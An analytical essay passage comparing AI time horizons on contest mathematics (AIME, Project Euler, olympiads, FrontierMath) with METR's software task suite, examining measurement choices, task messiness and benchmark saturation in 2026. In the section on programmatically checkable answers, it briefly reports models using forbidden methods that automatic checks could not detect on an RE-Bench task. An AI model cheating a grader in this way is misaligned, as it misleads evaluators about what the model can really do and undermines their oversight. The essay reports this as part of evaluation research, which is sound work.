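Most of the software figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, the larger task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, but Grok 4's comes from the original suite. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is METR's, and Cotra (2026) gives its interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

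Grok 4 is the only model in the table with both kinds of mathematics horizon. They differ by a factor of 17, which is more than either differs from its software horizon. The AIME figure is rough because it is based on AIME times and Grok 4's average score across three contests, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. Any claim that mathematics is ahead of or behind software therefore needs to specify the mathematics test and the people whose times are used.

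Growth rates differ much less. Software horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024 on Time Horizon 1.1, while mathematics horizons have doubled about every three months on the Mock AIME and every 75 to 90 days on Project Euler.

### Failed human attempts

METR adjusted AIME times for failed human attempts but did not adjust software times. It acknowledged that this may bias its software horizons downwards compared with other domains.

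*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the software data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. This could explain much of o3's apparent lead in mathematics. The calculation below uses Vals AI's AIME score of 85.3% for o3, the lower of the two scores behind the table above.

| Failed human attempts | AIME horizon | Software horizon | AIME relative to software |
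| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counted for the AIME only, as METR did | 4.1 hours | 2.0 hours | 2.0 times as long |
| Counted for both | 4.1 hours | 2.6 to 3.0 hours | 1.4 to 1.6 times as long |
| Counted for neither | 1.5 hours | 2.0 hours | 0.7 times as long |

Applying a more direct version of METR's AIME adjustment to software would nearly eliminate o3's lead in mathematics. People succeeded in 51% of their attempts at the longer software tasks in the original suite. Dividing all the software times by 0.51 would give o3 a software horizon of 3.9 hours, compared with 4.1 hours on the AIME. This probably overcorrects, since some of those people failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. With the higher AIME score of 91.6%, o3 stays ahead in mathematics even without adjusting for human failures in either domain, at 3.1 hours against 2.0.

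Differences in how failed attempts are counted cannot explain why horizons are shorter on Project Euler than in software, because both sets of times exclude failed attempts. Counting them only in software would widen the gap.

### Whose times set the scale

Most of METR's software contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they start each task without the background knowledge that someone in the job would have. METR therefore thinks the contractors' times are probably longer than an expert would need in ordinary work. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would also be faster than the contractors.

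Claude Opus 4.6's Project Euler horizon is based on near-record human times, while its software horizon of 12 hours is based on the times of skilled but less exceptional professionals. With a slower group of Project Euler solvers, the mathematics horizon would be the longer of the two. The horizons would be equal for a group somewhere between the fastest 20 solvers and the fastest 50. However, late starts inflate those solvers' times, so equal horizons would not show that the group is as skilled as METR's contractors.

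Timing different people on the software tasks could have an equally large effect. In METR's comparisons, its contractors took at least five times as long as the staff who maintained a project. If every software time were five times shorter, Claude Opus 4.6's software horizon would fall to 2.4 hours, below its 3.4 hours on Project Euler. The staff already knew the code, however, so the factor of five reflects familiarity as well as skill.

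Stronger reference solvers would shorten the mathematics horizon on the AIME. If the reference solver were a contestant who scores about 14 out of 15, o3's horizon at the lower score would drop from four hours to under two, slightly shorter than its software horizon.

### The limits of the two tests

In 2025 the AIME became too easy to measure the best models, and in 2026 METR's software suite did too. Most of the range given for o3 on the AIME is extrapolated. METR warns that its software measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound. Its interval extends well past 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

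The intervals for software horizons are wide because the task suite has few long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 narrowed them somewhat; for Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the new suite also raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. A 50% difference between mathematics and software horizons could therefore disappear when the suite is next revised.

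*How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the LessWrong user shash42, notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the horizons of the best 2025 models fell. METR's fitted curve put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, although the model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It never succeeded on tasks of two to four hours, but there were only six of these, mostly from cybersecurity contests.

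Repeating each task several times does little to make up for having so few tasks, because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much a few tasks can affect Claude Opus 4.6's software horizon. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public reduces it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from machine-learning research problems in RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on three of these problems, while Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in none, a quarter and half of its runs on them, respectively. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers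 the high scores legitimate. With only the private tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's software horizon is 2.1 times as long as its Project Euler horizon, instead of 3.5 times.

Errors in human times add further uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction for this lowers these horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Using other reasonable success curves lowers recent horizons by up to 35%. Correcting a fitting mistake in March 2026 had also reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The software figures from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 in the table predate that correction.

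Most of these adjustments shorten software horizons, while counting failed attempts lengthens them. ErnestScribbler also considered an error that affects all the human times in the same direction. If that error were as large as the typical difference between two people's times, it would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the estimated trend is much more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves.

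GPT-5's time horizon is six times as long on software as on Project Euler, and the intervals do not overlap, so the software lead is well supported if one accepts the reference solvers. The lead is less certain for Claude Opus 4.6, because the intervals overlap and the private-task result alone removes much of the gap.

METR has since updated its software evaluations, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results from them on November 20, 2026. The updated suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The evaluations also tested judgement, for example by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should give more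 reliable horizon estimates for the best models, but open-ended tasks have less in common with contest problems, which have checkable answers or proofs.

### Why equal ratios are not equal gains

Saying that one horizon is three times another suggests that the difference in ability is the same wherever the two horizons fall. In software it is not, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Using results from 26 AI systems, they replaced METR's straight-line relationship with

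$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time and α is the AI system's ability. The function f, which is the same for all the systems, converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can curve, but it cannot decrease as tasks get longer. METR's method assumes f is a straight line. A second version of the model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and allows for similarities between related tasks.

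Both versions predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The 50% horizon is the time at which f equals α/β, so where f is nearly flat, a small increase in ability makes the horizon much longer. A system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of any length.

GPT-4o's software horizon of five minutes falls in this flat region, where a small difference in ability could change the figure several-fold. The fivefold gap between its software and AIME horizons is therefore weak evidence of how much better it was at software. The horizons of the strongest systems hardly change under the new models, so the flat region does not undermine the software figures for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6.

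A ratio between two domains raises a further problem, because each domain has its own f. Nguyen and Fithian estimated f only for software. Contest problems may also have a flat region, perhaps at different lengths. If Project Euler had one around 20 to 30 minutes, where Grok 4 and GPT-5 have their horizons, a small shortfall in ability could account for much of their apparent deficit. Human time predicts success well overall on the 50 problems in that dataset, but 50 problems are too few to rule out a flat region.

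Comparing abilities directly would not solve this problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that their ability estimates, α, matched METR's published software horizons almost exactly after rescaling, so α is a reasonable measure of progress within software. But α has no natural unit, so comparing a software α with a mathematics α cannot show which ability is greater. Human times provide a common unit, though the result then depends on whose times are used and on the shape of f in both domains.

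Comparing success rates at several human times is more informative than taking the ratio of the 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% software horizon is a little over an hour, which implies a slope of about 0.4. On Project Euler, its slope is 0.98. Each doubling of human time therefore divides its odds of success by about 1.5 in software and 2.7 on Project Euler. The logistic curves give these success rates:

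| Human time | Project Euler | METR software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 98% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 85% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 44% | 65% |
| 12 hours | 14% | 50% |

On these curves, Claude Opus 4.6 does slightly better in mathematics on tasks of up to about an hour and clearly better in software on longer tasks. Its 80% horizons are nearly equal in the two domains, but its 50% horizon is 3.5 times as long in software as in mathematics.

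The slight lead in mathematics on short tasks may come from AI systems occasionally failing very easy software tasks, which makes the whole fitted software curve shallower. When METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6's curve as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. With those figures, the software horizon is 2.7 times as long as the Project Euler horizon at 50% success and at least 1.6 times as long at 80%.

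## Why long contest problems may suit AI better than long software tasks

Differences in how METR counted human times explain much of why o3's time horizon is longer on the AIME than on software tasks. Some of the gap may also exist because contest problems have features that could make them easier for AI than software tasks that take people equally long. Any such explanation also has to fit the Project Euler results, where time horizons were shorter than on software tasks.

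### Answers that a program can check

Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers they know. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the successful solutions and less likely to reason as it did in the failed ones. Nobody has to read the solutions, so developers can repeat this over huge numbers of problems. METR cites DeepSeek's R1 as an example.

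A model learns little from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail, because it has no successes to compare with failures. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of including at least one success, but four have only a 19% chance. Being able to run many attempts therefore matters most on hard problems. This is very easy to do with contest problems, since they need no set-up and checking an AIME answer means comparing two whole numbers.

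If this is the main cause, AI should improve quickly wherever answers are easy to check. METR's 2025 comparison fits this explanation, since competitive programming and science questions had horizons similar to contest mathematics. Litt saw the same pattern within mathematics, saying in an interview with Epoch AI that models were better at optimization than at algebraic geometry or number theory. He thought experts at OpenAI had generated a lot of training data for optimization.

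However, programs can check software too. They score every task in METR's suite, and Kwa pointed out that anything a program can grade can also be used for training. Kwa and colleagues suggested that such training could explain why software horizons may have grown faster since 2024. *How to game the METR plot* proposes training on cybersecurity contests as a way for developers to raise their software horizons.

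The remaining difference is in how much computing the checks need and how good they are. A software attempt needs a working computer environment for as long as it runs. Kwa and colleagues used about 50,000 processor hours and 2,000 hours on H100s, a type of AI chip, to run the task environments, not counting the computing for the models. One RE-Bench task is to speed up a script that trains a model, and scoring each attempt requires running the script.

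Software tests are also easier to fool than an answer key. METR uses automatic searches and human reviewers to look for runs where a model scored well by cheating. On one RE-Bench task, models sometimes used forbidden methods in indirect ways that automatic checks could not detect. Training against such tests would reward cheating as well as honest work. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Training on checkable tasks should therefore work in both domains, but give more reliable results per dollar in contest mathematics.

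### Problems contained in a few lines of text

A contest problem states everything the solver needs to know. In a software task, the solver often has to find information in files and documentation, and each action can change the conditions for the next. If these complications matter, AI should do worse on tasks with more of them, even when the tasks take people the same amount of time.

To test this on the tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work "messier" than a typical benchmark task, such as novel situations, limited resources, real-time coordination and irreversible mistakes. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each task had, giving each task a score from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

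The researchers then compared AI success on each task with the success rate that its length would predict. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points. Messiness explained a quarter of the variation that length did not.

Most contest problems would score close to zero. Lowering the score from 3.2 to zero would add 26 percentage points to the success rate, so a system that succeeds half the time on a typical software task would succeed 76% of the time on an equally long task with none of the 16 features. With β = 0.6, that would make the horizon almost four times as long. This estimate is probably too high, because Kwa and colleagues chose the features partly because they seemed difficult for current models. The calculation also assumes that each point has the same effect all the way down to zero.

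The reasons o1 failed at software tasks also suggest that long contest problems may suit AI better. Kwa and colleagues read 32 of its failed runs and attributed only seven to faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic, errors that a contest problem would also expose. In 16, o1 gave up or submitted an answer too early, often before looking at all the code or information it needed. Newer models may fail for other reasons.

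One of the faults in METR's own software project shows how much hidden context can matter. Fixing it required only simple comments in 10 files. METR's staff did this in about five minutes, but a contractor took 93 minutes, and the AI models failed in all 30 attempts.

METR's tasks are still much tidier than everyday work. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) gives the example of email, which can depend on earlier conversations and the sender's preferences. METR's tasks need little such context. AI's advantage in contest mathematics should therefore be larger compared with ordinary software jobs than with METR's tasks.

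AI does worse on messier tasks but apparently improves on them just as fast. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both messier and tidier tasks. Self-contained problems would therefore give AI a fairly constant advantage in mathematics, which is consistent with the similar doubling times in mathematics and software. But Project Euler problems are also tidy, so the short horizons there need another explanation, such as the site's exceptionally fast reference solvers.

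### Search and dependent steps

METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, rather than solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems. Each repair reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. By contrast, much of the time spent on a hard contest problem may go into looking for the right idea, which several people could do at once.

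METR's AIME times include this kind of parallel work. Most of the 238 minutes assigned to the last question is time other people spent on failed attempts, so solving it doesn't show that a model can keep a four-hour piece of work on track.

A simple example shows why the difference could matter. Suppose a software task is a chain of 15-minute steps, and an AI gets each step right 90% of the time. Now suppose a mathematics problem needs one idea, and a person takes 15 minutes to test each candidate. In this example, the AI is half as likely as the person to find the right idea on any one try, but it can make 100 tries and recognize the right one.

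| Human time | AI success on a chain of steps | AI success in a search for one idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 43% | Over 99% |
| 8 hours | 3% | 79% |
| 24 hours | Under 0.1% | 41% |

Chess is an extreme case of a game that suits machine search. Ho reports a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, in which chess programs of the early 1990s already had time horizons of hours or days. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and human time.

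Claude Opus 4.6's odds of success fall faster with the time humans need on Project Euler than on METR's software suite. This is evidence against search being the main reason for any AI advantage in mathematics, because the odds should then fall more slowly in mathematics than in software. The comparison is imperfect because METR's suite mixes many kinds of task, and differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length make the fitted curve shallower.

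A steep fall in success does not prove that a problem has many steps. In its 2025 comparison, METR found a steep slope for competitive programming and suspected that the hard questions were harder in ways other than length. The same may be true of Project Euler, where Holmes and Schmitt think a solution usually depends on one key simplification.

Contest problems also contain chains of steps. Holmes and Schmitt cite MATH², a benchmark whose problems combine skills from the original MATH dataset. A model's success rate on these problems is roughly the product of its success rates on the individual skills. A model that manages one skill 90% of the time and another 80% of the time would solve about 72% of problems that need both.

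The newsletter Lemmata (2025) reviewed models' solutions to the first 2025 AIME and found that most questions needed one or two fairly standard ideas and a lot of careful working. The hardest questions needed ideas that were harder to spot, but this was not the main source of the exam's difficulty. Search therefore explains success on olympiad problems better than it explains success on the AIME.

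### Calculation in place of insight

The time a person needs to solve a problem depends on the method, and AI models often use different methods from people. They can recall many standard techniques and carry out long calculations that a contestant would try to avoid. So they should do unusually well on problems where people spend a long time looking for a shortcut but a slower method also works.

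Problem 9 of the first 2025 AIME is a good example. It takes the parabola y = x² − 4, rotates it 60° counterclockwise about the origin, and asks for the point in the fourth quadrant where the two curves meet. In that quadrant, x is positive and y is negative. According to Lemmata, every model that solved the problem did so by direct calculation with coordinates. A standard formula gives the equation of the rotated parabola:

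$$x^2 + 2\sqrt{3}\,xy + 3y^2 + 2\sqrt{3}\,x - 2y - 16 = 0$$

Replacing y with x² − 4 leaves an equation in x alone:

$$3x^4 + 2\sqrt{3}\,x^3 - 25x^2 - 6\sqrt{3}\,x + 40 = 0$$

The curves cross four times, so this equation has four solutions. Only one of them gives a point in the fourth quadrant, x = (√19 − √3)/2, or about 1.31. Putting this into y = x² − 4 gives y = (3 − √57)/2, or about −2.27. The answer to the exam problem is the sum of the three whole numbers in that expression, 3 + 57 + 2 = 62.

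There is a much shorter solution that uses symmetry. The original parabola is symmetric about the y-axis, and the rotated one is symmetric about a line 60° further round. The line halfway between these two axes is y = −√3x, and reflecting in it swaps the two parabolas. Any point where the original parabola crosses this line must therefore lie on both curves. Setting x² − 4 equal to −√3x gives

$$x^2 + \sqrt{3}\,x - 4 = 0$$

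This is a quadratic equation, and its positive solution is the same x as before. A contestant who misses the symmetry has to solve the fourth-degree equation by hand, which is slow and error-prone. The extra algebra adds little difficulty for a model.

Lemmata found the same split on Problem 2, which asks for an area. People can solve it by matching pieces of equal size, but o1 used coordinates. Both problems are geometry, so the models may be weak at geometric insight and have no other method. A reader who had written physics questions for another benchmark commented on the article that o3-mini behaved similarly on one question that takes two lines of algebra. It set up coordinates and worked out everything explicitly, which would take a person 20 times as long.

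Recall and calculation don't solve every contest problem. Problem 14 depends on the Fermat point of a triangle, the point with the smallest total distance to the three corners. Both o1 and o3-mini mentioned Fermat points in some of their attempts but made little use of them. Even when given the idea as a hint, o3-mini calculated the answer wrongly. In one attempt, o1 reached the right answer through completely wrong reasoning, so grading only the final answer can give credit for a solution that doesn't work.

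Broad recall also helps AI in software, perhaps even more than in contests. METR's contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection. METR says AI agents work faster partly because they need to look up less. Strong contestants have usually learned the standard techniques in advance, so a model's recall saves less of the time a human would spend on a contest problem.

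Calculation gives AI the largest advantage over people when they have to work by hand, as they do on the AIME but not on Project Euler. This could help explain why AI's time horizons are longer in mathematics than in software only on the AIME, although the two tests also use very different reference solvers. More generally, *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether different kinds of difficulty, such as computational and scientific, can be measured in a common unit of time.

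### Computing power and repeated attempts

A model can also do better on contest problems if its developer allows more compute and more attempts than METR allows on software tasks. If this caused the lead in mathematics, the lead should shrink when both kinds of test have the same limits.

Repeated attempts at an AIME problem are easy to combine, since a program can submit the most common answer. Two correct pieces of software are rarely identical, so choosing among attempts usually requires tests or a judgement about the code. METR's set-up for o1 generated six possible actions at each step and chose the one the model rated highest, but METR counted each complete run as a separate success or failure.

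The AI models could have made more attempts and still cost less than an engineer. Kwa and colleagues found that over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as the human work, based on an engineer's pay of about $144 an hour. For a two-hour task, that means less than $29. Longer runs would probably have helped less than extra attempts, because most models' success rates levelled off far below the token limit.

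Repeated attempts explain little of the lead on the AIME. METR based its Mock AIME horizons on tests that Epoch AI ran under standardized conditions, and o1 already did well on the official exam with one attempt per question. Repeated attempts matter more for the olympiad gold medals, since Google DeepMind's system explored several solutions in parallel. Even there, the benefit may shrink as problems get harder. Holmes and Schmitt suggest that programs built around a model lead it to search for longer, and in their limited data the cost of that search grew faster than the time humans needed.

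### Differences between developers

How well models do at mathematics relative to software also depends on the developer, so the nature of contest problems cannot be the full explanation. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models do better on software benchmarks, and worse on mathematics benchmarks, than their general ability predicts. The software strength appears in most generations of Claude, but the mathematics weakness may be disappearing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general level in mathematics.

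General ability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes mathematics and software versions of the index, which keep the existing estimate of each benchmark's difficulty but re-estimate the model's ability from the benchmarks in one domain only. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

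In September 2026, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, was stronger in mathematics than in software. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists its scores as 170 in mathematics, 166 overall and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra overall (164) but higher in software (167).

These scores compare models with one another, not with people, so they cannot show whether a model's horizon is longer in mathematics or in software. Epoch AI also scales both versions to rise at the same pace as the general index, so they cannot be used to compare long-term progress in the two domains. Still, at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software represents about five months of progress. If horizons double every three months, they would become about three times as long in that time.

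The opposite patterns most likely come from developers' different training choices, though Epoch AI did not test this. Rapid gains at Anthropic also suggest it, because the structure of mathematics problems did not change between its models. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of expert-level problems. Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5.

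Training choices still matter less than the choice of test. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a larger gap between its software and Project Euler time horizons, in favor of software, than Claude Opus 4.6 does. If training choices determined which domain had the longer horizon, Claude models should have the larger gap. However, the uncertainty is large and the two models are six months apart.

### Research mathematics and other long work

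Litt doubts that mathematics has any special advantage once the work takes months. In remarks that Willison (2025) quoted after the olympiad results, Litt listed the obstacles to research by AI as long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought many of these also prevented AI from doing other jobs. In January 2026 he told Epoch AI that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. He said he would not be surprised to see high-quality mathematical research once they could do software tasks of that size.

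AI has progressed in research faster than Litt first expected. In March 2025 he offered Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1 that by 2030 AI would not write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost similar to that of human experts. By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude made a major advance on the distribution of prime numbers. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed a new idea and that the result seemed to provide one. METR's software tasks at the time were far too short to show whether AI could also complete six-month software projects.

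Such results may not require months of connected work. People can spend months on an open problem because they try many approaches that fail, or because few experts have time for it. In Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt*, Litt suggests that models carry out a similar undirected search but persist through far more dead ends. He thinks this could settle some well-known conjectures using ideas that mathematicians already have. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao similarly described much of the recent work with AI as "throwing things at the wall to see what sticks".

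Litt's view may apply better to building new theories, where each definition and result depends on earlier ones, much as each repair in METR's debugging example depends on earlier repairs. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said after the company's 2026 results that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics.

### The causes that best fit the evidence

The self-contained form of contest problems has the most direct support as an explanation, because Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of messiness after allowing for task length. It can explain a lead of up to about fourfold, but not why Claude and GPT models have opposite relative strengths. Training explains that better, and easy, reliable answer checks probably also contributed to the very fast rise in AIME scores. The advantage in hand calculation is less certain, but it fits the contrast between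 the AIME and Project Euler. Search is a weaker explanation for contest horizons, since success on Project Euler falls so steeply with human time, and repeated attempts matter mainly for the olympiad results. Nobody has yet separated these causes by giving the same models and people contest problems and equally tidy software tasks, with equal computing for both.

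## Contest problems too easy for the best models, 2026

By summer 2026, the best AI systems were solving nearly every problem in school mathematics contests, from the AIME to the IMO. These contests therefore provide almost none of the failures needed to estimate a 50% time horizon.

### Contest scores in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME (30 problems) and the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (33 problems), according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, which reports MathArena's results up to May. MathArena considers both contests saturated and now finds them useful mainly for testing smaller models.

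Scores on proofs rose even faster. The best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it, but GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 exam. On the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, the official jury gave 86% to a DeepSeek model running inside a larger program. That score would have placed it among the top three human entrants.

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced the first perfect scores by AI systems at the 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai in July, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu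 said the rules banned human intervention and that its solutions went to the IMO's organisers for marking.

Other systems soon matched them. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four solutions to each problem, without tools, and a panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. MathArena had found two of these judges too generous on the USAMO. One, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had given Claude Opus 4.6 66%, compared with 47% after human review. But human experts also marked one of Claude Opus 5's solutions to each problem, chosen in advance, and gave all six full marks. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported perfect scores for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI.

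Even cheap models can now reach the IMO gold-medal score, which was 29 points in 2026. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-agent company Cline, describes a test in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model anyone can download, scored 30. The run cost 12 cents, about 1/140 of the cost of the same test with Claude Fable 5.

### What a near-perfect score does to the horizon

Suppose every problem in a contest takes a person the same time t, and a system solves a share p of them. Rearranging the logistic curve gives the horizon:

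$$h = t \times 2^{\,\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)/\beta}$$

As p approaches 1, the odds p/(1 − p) grow without limit, and so does the horizon. The table gives the horizon as a multiple of the problem length, for METR's average software slope and a slope twice as steep.

| Score | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 × | 1 × |
| 80% | 5 × | 2.2 × |
| 90% | 13 × | 3.6 × |
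| 95% | 30 × | 5.5 × |
| 97% | 55 × | 7.4 × |
| 99% | 200 × | 14 × |
| 100% | No finite value | No finite value |

At 12 minutes per AIME question, GPT-5.5's score of 97% implies a horizon of 11 hours with the shallower slope and an hour and a half with the steeper one. Using METR's success-adjusted times and β = 0.6 gives 36 hours, nine times as long as the hardest question takes. GPT-5.5 failed too few questions to show which slope is right.

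A single flawed problem can also change the estimate by more than a factor of two. If an answer key has one wrong answer out of 30, a perfect system scores 29 and has a horizon of 49 problem lengths. A system that also misses one other problem scores 28 and has a horizon of 21.

On the USAMO, small deductions by graders can also change the estimated time horizon greatly. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 exam, just over one point out of 42 below GPT-5.5. Treating the share of points as a success rate and each problem as 90 minutes long gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of about 50 hours and GPT-5.5 one of about 150 hours.

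A perfect score gives no finite horizon, but it does support a lower bound. A system that solves each problem with probability p gets all n of them right with probability pⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

The lowest success rate consistent with a perfect score on 30 AIME questions is 90%, which gives a horizon of at least 2.7 hours with β = 0.6. For the six IMO problems, the lowest rate is 61%, which gives at least 2.5 hours. Both bounds are shorter than GPT-5.4's 4.3-hour horizon on Project Euler, where the human times come from much faster solvers. A perfect olympiad score in 2026 therefore adds little to what researchers could already conclude about horizons.

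Claude Opus 5's 24 correct solutions would raise the lower bound to 15 hours if they were independent, but repeated attempts are seldom independent, so the 24 provide little more evidence than six would. Success-adjusted times would raise the bound more if most contestants failed the hardest problems, as they did in 2025, but the range of times would still end at the hardest problem in the contest.

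Another approach is to keep only the contest problems that AI fails. MathArena built a set called Apex from 12 problems in 2025 contests that no model it tested in August 2025 could solve. By May 2026, the best score on Apex was 80%, and it was 94% on a companion set of 48 problems that at least one of the original models had failed.

Problem sets selected to be hard for models, such as Apex, include problems that the best models fail, but they weaken the link between model success and human solving time. For example, of the problems that take people 30 minutes, Apex contains only those that were unusually hard for the models of 2025. A time horizon fitted to Apex would be too short for those models and would grow too fast as newer models caught up.

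### Rating difficulty instead of time

In 2025, Epoch AI sorted contest problems by difficulty rather than by how long they take people to solve. It combined Art of Problem Solving's 10-point scale, which rates groups of problems in many contests, with Evan Chen's ratings of individual olympiad problems. The results below are from after GPT-5's release in August 2025.

| Level | Problems | Best AI results in 2025 |
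| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | AIME 1–3 | Above 95% |
| 3 | AIME 4–6 | Above 95% |
| 4 | AIME 7–10 | Above 95% |
| 5 | AIME 11–13 | Above 95% |
| 6 | AIME 14–15 | 69% (GPT-5) |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO problems that Chen rates 5–15 | Models solved all five at least once |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO problems that Chen rates 20–35 | Unreleased or internally tested systems solved all four |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO problems that Chen rates 40–50 | No model solved either of the two |

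Epoch AI left out level 1, which covers ordinary school word problems, and level 10, which covers historically hard problems generally unsuitable even for very hard contests.

The scale distinguishes problems that models solve unreliably from those they lack the ability to solve. GPT-5 scored 69% at level 6 but solved each of the four problems at least once in four attempts. At level 9, the models made no meaningful progress. In Epoch AI's tests, the public version of Google's Deep Think failed all ten attempts at each of two 2024 IMO problems, one at level 8 and one at level 9.

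Difficulty ratings don't require a reference solver, but they have no unit, so the step from level 7 to level 8 may not be the same size as the step from level 3 to level 4. Human solving times can give a rough conversion for the lower levels. On METR's success-adjusted times, if the log-odds of success fall by the same amount at each level, the average level 6 problem takes about 35 times as long as the average level 2 problem, or about 2.4 times as long per level. Levels 7 to 9 cannot be converted this way without solving times for each olympiad problem.

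Like METR's AIME times, the ratings have the weakness of being based on a question's position in the exam. They also include few problems at the top levels, with four at level 6 and two at level 9. The scale has little room left to measure stronger systems, because Art of Problem Solving rates an average third or sixth problem at the IMO as level 9, and several systems solved both in 2026.

### FrontierMath and its specialists

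FrontierMath extends well beyond contest mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tiers 1 to 3 have 295 problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 has 43 research-level problems. Every answer is a number, formula or other object that a program can check, and models may run Python code while they work.

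The best models have nearly saturated the top tier too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, up from 88% for Claude Fable 5. With 41 private problems, 98% is about one failure. If Tier 4 problems took a specialist 16 hours on average, one failure would give a horizon of about 1,100 hours with β = 0.6, and two would give about 500 hours. Neither estimate means much, because no problem in the set takes a specialist nearly that long.

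In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On June 12, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

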